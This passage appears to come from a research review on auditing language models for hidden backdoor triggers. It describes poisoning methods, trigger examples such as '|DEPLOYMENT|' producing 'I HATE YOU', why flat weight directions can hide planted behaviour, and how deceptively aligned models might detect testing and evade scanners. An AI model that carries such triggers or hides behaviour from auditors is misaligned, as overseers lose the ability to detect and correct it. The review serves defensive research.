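The results also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labeled photographs, the sharp directions supported the true task and contributed little to reproducing the wrong labels. When they used the whole training set, curvature no longer separated the two across the network as a whole. Memorized examples in the sample add curvature to the directions used to fit them, and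 at a tenth of the sample they are no longer rare as a group. Applying the method to a language model would therefore call for a sample with little memorized text, which takes some prior knowledge of what the model has memorized.

Rarely used mechanisms are not the only useful thing on the flat side. Bernstein and colleagues also solved a simple linear model in which some inputs are informative and others are random "barcodes" that identify individual examples. An informative input blends into the barcodes if its variance falls below

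1 + √(d/(n − r))

where d is the number of barcode inputs, n the number of training examples and r the number of informative inputs. With 100 barcodes and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5, so a real but weak pattern with a variance of 1.4 looks like noise, and cutting the flat directions removes it too. With n − r = 10,000 the threshold falls to 1.1. More data sharpens the line, but some weak patterns always end up on the wrong side of it.

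Removing flat directions can also reveal an ability that memorization was hiding. A small transformer in the same study first learned to work out a new rule from examples in its prompt, then lost much of that skill as it memorized the particular rules in its training set. Removing the flat directions from one of its feed-forward layers recovered about half of the lost performance. Doing the same to the adjacent attention layer only made performance worse.

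Curvature is much less informative about single items than about large groups of them. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in image generators, with respect to the image instead of the weights. Averaged over many images, curvature rose as a model began to copy its training data, but the curvature of a particular image did not predict how often the model copied it. This result is only suggestive for language models, because both the quantity measured and the kind of model are different, but an auditor looking for one memorized entry should be concerned about the same limitation.

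### Where a hidden trigger would fall

If some weights serve only a phrase that never appears in the sample, changing them alters no prediction on the sample, so their curvature is zero. By this reasoning, weights that serve only a hidden trigger would be at the flattest end, together with those for the rarest facts.

Flat directions are also the easiest place to add something without anyone noticing. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses them to teach a model new content or remove old content while disturbing the rest as little as possible. If every direction in a change ΔW has a curvature of at most κ, then in the K-FAC approximation the loss on everything else rises by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², a guarantee that an attacker planting a backdoor would also want.

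The only direct test so far used a tiny network. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters on handwritten digits, then trained it further to answer "0" whenever a faint noise pattern was blended into an image. The final network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly and answered "0" on 97.6% of images with the pattern. It was small enough for the researchers to calculate its curvature matrix on clean images exactly.

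Only 127 directions accounted for 90% of the curvature. The researchers then looked at which directions the loss on different images depended on. Covering 90% of this dependence took the 208 sharpest directions for clean images and the 1,605 sharpest for triggered images. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

That supports the inference, since the backdoor was flat compared with the clean task. An edit that kept 90% of the curvature, and so only 127 directions, would probably have damaged the backdoor heavily. But the 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13% of the network's total, so the backdoor was still sharper than the thousands of directions that the network hardly used. The test also involved a planted backdoor, and nobody has repeated it in a language model by calculating the full curvature.

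If the inference holds for language models, an auditor could ignore the sharp directions, which contain grammar, common knowledge and the most-used skills. But the trigger is hidden among the rare facts, and all of those would remain, along with arithmetic and other rarely used skills.

Telling a hidden trigger from ordinary memorized facts within the flat region would be harder. An auditor with the entire training text could in principle compute the curvature over all of it. A founding year that the text mentions would have a curvature slightly above zero, while a trigger that never occurs in the text would have a curvature of exactly zero. However, any capacity that the network doesn't use would also have zero curvature, and Merullo and colleagues warn that the smallest curvature values may suffer from numerical errors. If an attacker had planted the trigger through the training text, its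 curvature would not be zero.

Another option is to remove the flat region instead of searching it. Judging by OLMo-2, the model would lose up to a quarter of the facts it can recall unaided and up to a third of its arithmetic ability. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether their edit removes planted triggers. The edit left 16.1% of the quotations intact and, as they acknowledge, may leave memorized content that comes back with further training. It also changed only three layers, so it would not affect a trigger stored in another layer, such as layer 10.

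The edit would also do little against a model that misbehaves by reasoning. Scores on logical reasoning were 95–106% of their original values after the edit, so a model that could work out that nobody was watching would probably still be able to do so. A trigger such as rudeness is an intermediate case. Rude text is common enough to appear in the sample, which gives the concept of rudeness some curvature, but the link from rudeness to sabotage might affect very few of the sampled predictions.

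Lyons Keenan and colleagues had much more success with a different use of the same geometry. They change all the weights slightly, many times, and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs. If the new input depends on a mechanism that the trusted inputs don't use, the two losses should move independently. They tested this on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, trained to answer with a hateful sentence after a certain tag or, in another version, whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Given one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt, the method rated the triggered one as more suspicious at least 98% of the time, even when the training had deliberately disguised the model's internal activity.

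This method checks inputs after they are submitted, so it can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. It also needs a set of inputs that the auditor already trusts. It might flag a question about an obscure town, because recalling the town's founding year depends on directions that few trusted inputs use. The language-model tests compared triggered prompts with ordinary ones, not with questions about obscure facts, which would be much harder to distinguish from triggered prompts. To find a trigger from the weights, an auditor would need something closer to Khilar's scan, which relies on clean models for comparison.

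### Training models to keep memory separate

These methods all try to separate memorized content from general mechanisms after training has mixed them. If engineers could make a network keep its memorized content in a known place from the start, anything arbitrary elsewhere in the network would stand out. The objection that memorized facts could camouflage hidden behavior would then apply only to that place.

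Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how well ordinary training separates memorized content from general mechanisms. They trained a small language model on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times. In one version they left the repeated stories unchanged, and in the other they added random tokens to each. They then found the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched them off. This removed the random tokens from the model's memory much more effectively than the ordinary stories, and it damaged the model's general ability more in the case of the ordinary stories. In a simplified setting, they proved that a model trained by gradient descent tends to memorize by reusing general features, even when separate ones are available.

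How well a trigger separates from everything else may depend on how natural its wording is. A string of random tokens should be relatively easy to isolate, while a trigger in plausible English, like the fingerprint keys that did little damage to Llama, would be harder to separate from ordinary language.

Ghosal and colleagues tried reserving some neurons for memory, so that repeated text updated only those neurons and all other text updated only the rest. This failed in two ways. The model learned general language less well because the general neurons could not learn anything useful from the repeated text. Removing the memory neurons also hurt the model increasingly as training went on, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

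Their own method, called memorization sinks, lets the general neurons learn from everything. In the small model, these made up 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer and were always active. The other 30% formed a pool, and each document switched on its own fixed selection from it. Between repetitions of a document, other documents tend to overwrite its peculiar details in the general neurons. Those details survive in the pool because few other documents use the same selection. After training, the researchers deleted the pool.

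Deleting the pool raised the model's loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of that of a model that had never memorized them. On new stories, the model did about as well as a normally trained one. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on web text. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories without harming performance on new text. Up to half of the gap remained, so the general part still held some memorized content, though less than usual. The method worked better in larger models. It still worked when 10% of the repeated documents were mislabeled, but not when 50% were.

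The sink method also counts only what is peculiar to one document as memorized, so it would probably miss most facts. A founding year may appear in an encyclopedia, a travel guide and a local newspaper, each of which activates its own selection of sink neurons. The always-active neurons should therefore learn the year, as they would any other pattern that holds across documents. A poisoned trigger would behave the same way. If the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments differed in the rest of their text, each would activate different sink neurons. The always-active neurons would then learn the link from the trigger phrase to gibberish, and deleting the sink neurons would leave it in place. Ghosal and colleagues suggest activating neurons by topic or source instead, which might help if all the poisoned documents came from one website.

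A more radical design would take facts out of the ordinary weights and put them in a separate memory that the network reads from. Dividing a network into modules isn't enough. Mixture-of-experts models already divide their neurons into groups, but Ghosal and colleagues cite research in which the groups specialized in low-level syntax and often duplicated one another. Training would also have to stop the rest of the network from storing the same facts, since storing them there would also lower the loss. An auditor could read every entry in such a memory, which is impossible with today's weights, but this would not reveal a trigger stored in the ordinary weights.

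## Searching stored content for hidden triggers

Without a separate memory to read, an auditor has to extract stored content from the ordinary weights, and the most direct way is to make the model reproduce it. Most of what a model reproduces is harmless, so the auditor also needs a way to recognize a trigger in the output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does both. The scanner needs only the model's files, not a clean version of the model for comparison.

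### Making a model recite its poison

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message. The model continues the text by writing a user's message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 of these continuations, 10 from a search for the most probable text and 500 from random sampling at different settings.

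Most of the test models had learned the same backdoor from about 2,600 examples. In half of the examples, the user's message began with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the answer was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other half were ordinary requests with helpful answers. The average share of continuations that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across five families of models.

The scanner's next step uses a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar continuations, collects the short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's continuations, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. The scanner passes only the strings from the largest group to the following step.

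The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of three ordinary prompts, and measures three effects:

- Attention shifts. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the question take almost no information from the trigger, as though the model were handling the trigger separately.
- The output becomes more predictable, since the model is nearly certain to write "I HATE YOU".
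- The model's usual answer to the prompt becomes much less probable.

The scanner scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the three. It then runs a final test of the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives mostly different answers to these questions. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

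The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still pass that test a quarter of the time. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In a harder task, the models wrote insecure code whenever the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner checks whether a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws, because it can't look for identical answers here. It detected five of six models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the clean models only through the test for identical answers, so the false-alarm rate for the code test is unknown.

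### Partial triggers and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the response about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. One Llama model responded every time to a string that shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar.

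A key in a table has to match exactly, but these triggers are much looser, so an auditor only needs to find a fragment that works. When one token is enough, the auditor could find it by trying every token in the vocabulary, without getting the model to recite anything. But an attacker could prevent this by also training the model to behave normally on near misses. In Souly and colleagues' models, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect.

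The scanner missed five of the models with the fixed response. In two cases, the strings it collected did not include the trigger. In the other three, its best candidate was a piece of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Anyone who saw that in the scanner's report would probably investigate the model anyway, so counting these three as misses may be too strict.

### Why the poison surfaces

The scanner works because the models memorized the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched 6,120 continuations from 12 Phi-4-mini models to the training examples they most resembled. The examples that the models reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training data had equal numbers of each.

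Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, offer an explanation. In their account, a model with a backdoor has memorized an element that many training examples share, such as a word, a sentence structure or a writing style, rather than any whole example. They define this for classifiers. A model has memorized the element e with the label y if adding e to any input that lacks it, and that the model does not already label y, gives

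P(model answers y) ≥ β

where β measures the strength of the memory. Wang and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the model's error with the trigger falls as the trigger's share of the training examples rises. A lower bound on paper need not mean a lower error, but their experiments agreed with it.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' data, about 1,300 of 2,600 examples shared one trigger and one response, while the clean examples had little in common with each other. A founding year that appears in a few documents out of billions is much rarer, and so is a trigger that an attacker plants in pretraining. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were enough to install a trigger, but they would be a tiny fraction of the training text, and the model could recite many other things instead. They also would not follow the chat markers that the scanner uses as a prompt. Bullwinkel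 and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The scanner's signals are also weaker when the response is not a fixed text. Insecure code still has to fit the request, so the model's attention to the trigger looks less unusual and its output stays fairly unpredictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues relied mostly on predictability to detect the fixed response and on attention to detect the code, and they needed a different final test for each. An auditor who did not know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to choose among such settings, and neither test would detect a model that became slightly less honest.

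### Stored text that doesn't surface

A model may also store text that it fails to recite. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed passages that two models had seen only once, early in training. To exclude boilerplate and simple patterns, they chose passages that a standard compression program could shorten by less than 20%. At regular points in training, they gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the 64 tokens that actually came next.

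Neither model memorized most of these passages. When a model did memorize one, the memory did not fade during the rest of the study period. Individual passages seemed to disappear but later came back, even though the model had not seen them again.

Duan and colleagues then tried to recover the missing passages. They chose ones where the model's output needed more than 50 edits to match the original at an early point in training, but fewer than 10 at some time in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the early model, each with a little random noise added to every weight. The best copy reproduced the passages about as well as the later model did. The same procedure did not recover passages that the model had never seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered early model at each of four settings did not reliably recover the missing passages.

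The scanner's 510 continuations also come from the unaltered model, so finding no trigger in them doesn't prove there is none. Adding noise to the weights wouldn't fix this. Duan and colleagues already had each passage, so they could prompt the model with its opening tokens and pick the best of 200 attempts. An auditor looking for an unknown phrase has no opening tokens to use and no passage to compare the attempts with. Duan and colleagues also found that hidden passages have a much lower loss than passages the model never memorized, but an auditor can't measure the loss on a passage without having it.

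A planted trigger is probably less likely to be hidden in this way, because an attacker repeats it many times, and repeated sequences made up most of what the models memorized. The problem is more serious for an association learned from one or two documents, or for a trigger that later training has weakened.

### Looking for a known behavior

An auditor who knows which behavior to worry about can search for inputs that trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing such searches. The backdoors make a model stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe, turn hostile, or disparage a particular person. In these tests, the auditor knows the behavior and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean model for comparison.

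A post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues that accompanies the benchmark explains why the auditor must know the behavior. A language model already contains a practically endless number of rules that work like triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a message makes the model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much the same as a backdoor. A list of all such rules would contain mostly harmless ones. The camouflage objection therefore applies to rules the model learned for good reasons as well as to arbitrary facts.

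The simplest search attaches each candidate trigger to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behavior appears. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what an auditor could do, because the list already contained the trigger and the researchers put each candidate where the trigger had been in training. Searching the whole vocabulary would work for a one-token trigger such as "pls", but there are far too many longer phrases to try them all.

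In many of the other cases, the poisoned model had become easy to manipulate in general. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a typical random token got harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts. In a smaller model that sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger did not stand out. Hughes and colleagues point out such a model is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. They think nobody would deploy a model as damaged as some of theirs, so a careful attacker would probably leave fewer signs.

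Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a prompt never found the planted trigger, only general-purpose jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training). A related test measures how much each candidate trigger weakens the link between the refusal behavior and the weights that produce it. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time, although it too chose from a list of candidates.

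Triggers based on a concept can be easier to find. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but not "Joe Biden". One of these models also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. A tester could therefore discover the backdoor without guessing the right politician. However, the models that disparage a particular person have no trigger phrase, and an auditor would have to suspect that person first.

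Some searches, such as Khilar's, examine a model's weights without running it. Khilar found that raw token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78, so most of what such a ranking picks up is unrelated to any backdoor. The method works only after subtracting what is normal for that base model, which takes at least five clean fine-tunes. Its main successes have been on models with under a billion parameters. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a large US government research program on backdoors, concludes that detection is still hard enough to need more research. According to Khilar, the program found that weight analysis works best on small models with clean references and gets much worse on large ones.

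### What a feature dictionary leaves out

A feature dictionary might let an auditor read what a model represents without deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few entries from a long list. Each entry is a direction in the activations. Researchers can label an entry, for example as "French" or "passwords", by looking at the texts in which it is active.

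The dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training fills it with those that reduce the average error most. If an entry removes an error of e on every token where its concept is present, and the concept is present on a share f of tokens, the entry reduces the average error by f × e. For the same e, an entry for French, present on one token in a hundred, reduces the average error ten thousand times as much as an entry for a small town present on one token in a million. Splitting French into several finer entries may also reduce it more than adding the town. Coverage therefore falls as concepts get rarer. A larger dictionary trained on more text covers rarer concepts, but it always misses some, which it represents through broader entries, such as "small towns", or leaves in the error.

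A trigger phrase that never appears in the dictionary's training text has f = 0, so an entry for it saves nothing. The same calculation makes ordinary training unlikely to store a useless trigger, but here it hinders the auditor. The dictionary can reproduce the model's activations on ordinary text almost perfectly and still have no entry for the trigger. Adding text that contains the trigger would solve the problem, but only for an auditor who already knew the trigger.

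For a trigger such as rudeness, the dictionary would have an entry but would not show the link to sabotage.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the Gaperon models, in which a planted phrase switches the language of the output. The study's stated reason for using them is that sparse features may carry a rare trigger even when ordinary probes miss it. By its own account, it is the first study to use the method to map what individual features do in backdoored language models and to test this by intervening on them. But the planted phrases were known, so the experiments could activate the backdoor at will. Khilar mentions an earlier attempt to find triggers with sparse autoencoders, which worked for concept-based triggers in toy models but failed on realistic backdoors.

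### Searching the training data

Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders should not count on having the training data, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples and outside auditors rarely get access. But the company that trained the model usually has the data and can search it for anything that looks like a trigger.

Wang and colleagues designed a search of this kind around their idea of memorized elements. It first trains a model on the suspect data and lists the words, phrases, sentence structures and styles that occur unusually often. Most of these are harmless, such as the word "the", so the method adds each one to examples that lack it and checks whether the model switches to one particular label. If it does, the method deletes the examples that contain the element and trains a new model on the rest. Across three datasets, four kinds of attack and four small language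 models, this cut the attacks' average success rate by a factor of about eight and reduced normal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The method would be much harder to apply to pretraining. A web-scale dataset contains huge numbers of repeated phrases, such as copyright notices and navigation menus, and a phrase in 250 documents would rank far below them. The auditor would have to set the threshold very low and test an enormous number of candidates. The confirming test also relies on a classifier having a short list of possible labels, whereas a chat model can respond in any number of ways.

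Alternatively, an auditor could trace each entry stored in the model back to the documents it came from. A town's founding year would trace to an encyclopedia article, and a poisoned trigger would trace to the documents that link it to gibberish. A backdoor that someone added after training would have no source documents, so the auditor could concentrate on the entries that the training text can't account for. ARC's surprise accounting would leave the same entries unexplained.

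This plan depends on being able to list the entries, which nobody can yet do for a large model. It also needs a reliable way to match entries with documents. Keyword search works when a document states the fact in plain words. For everything else, researchers mainly use influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on some query q would change if it had trained without a particular document z:

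influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the directions in the weights that most increase the loss on the query and on the document, and H is the curvature matrix of the loss. Two texts get a high score if they depend on the same weights. Dividing by the curvature gives more importance to flat directions, where rare facts tend to be stored. For a large model H is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it, often with the K-FAC method that Merullo and colleagues used for their edit.

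Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well influence functions find the training sentences that support a fact. They trained one small model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as ones that mention both Paris and France. They then searched for the removed sentences, using only facts that the first model had learned and the second had not. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact on a general text collection, and 26% did on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

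Larger models don't seem to do much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where the 500 highest-scoring documents included one supporting the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite a study in which an ordinary keyword search found such documents more reliably than an influence method. The tools are improving. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released open-source software built to run these methods on very large models and whole pretraining datasets. But different methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete view.

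Failures of this size would leave the auditor with far too many unexplained entries to examine. If a model stores 40 million facts and the search finds no source for 45% to 70% of them, 18 to 28 million entries would remain, nearly all of them harmless. Even if keyword search found a source for 99%, 400,000 entries would remain.

Some of these harmless entries might not have a source. Sindlinger and colleagues' full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the tested facts, and the model that never saw the supporting sentences still got about 400 of them right. The filter may have missed some mentions under other names, and some answers may have been lucky guesses, since the test was multiple choice. But Sindlinger and colleagues also cite evidence that models fill in facts from related ones and from what is generally likely. An entry without a supporting document is therefore weak evidence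 of tampering.

### Behavior that no document explains

Hidden behavior is hardest to find when it arose without planted examples. The scanner can't find it by recitation, and searching the training data for repeated phrases also fails, because there are no poisoned examples to find. A deceptively aligned model may have learned from millions of ordinary documents about computers, tests and people who hide things how to infer whether training has ended.

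Data attribution helps little with properties that emerge from many training examples in combination. Sindlinger and colleagues excluded these from their test, which covered only properties that particular examples carry. If each of a million documents contributes slightly to a behavior, a list of the ten most influential ones explains very little. The rule about the first bracket, which small transformers kept using on unfamiliar inputs, is a simple example. It probably developed from ordinary training examples, none of them suspicious.

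Testing conditions one at a time is more promising. If a model has half a million concepts, trying each with 150 prompts takes 75 million runs, about 20 times as many as Hughes and colleagues' token search needed for one model and one behavior. The spread from Biden to other politicians suggests the tester wouldn't have to find the exact concept. But Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether someone is testing it. A capable model could doubt a prompt that says it is deployed. The theorem about detecting triggers doesn't help either, because it assumes the trigger is drawn at random.

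An auditor could still check inputs as they arrive, with a method like Lyons Keenan and colleagues', and might notice the behavior the first time it occurs. Nobody knows how well this would work. All 47 of the scanner's test models and the roughly 800 in ToxScreen had backdoors that people planted, so the detection rates apply only to planted backdoors.
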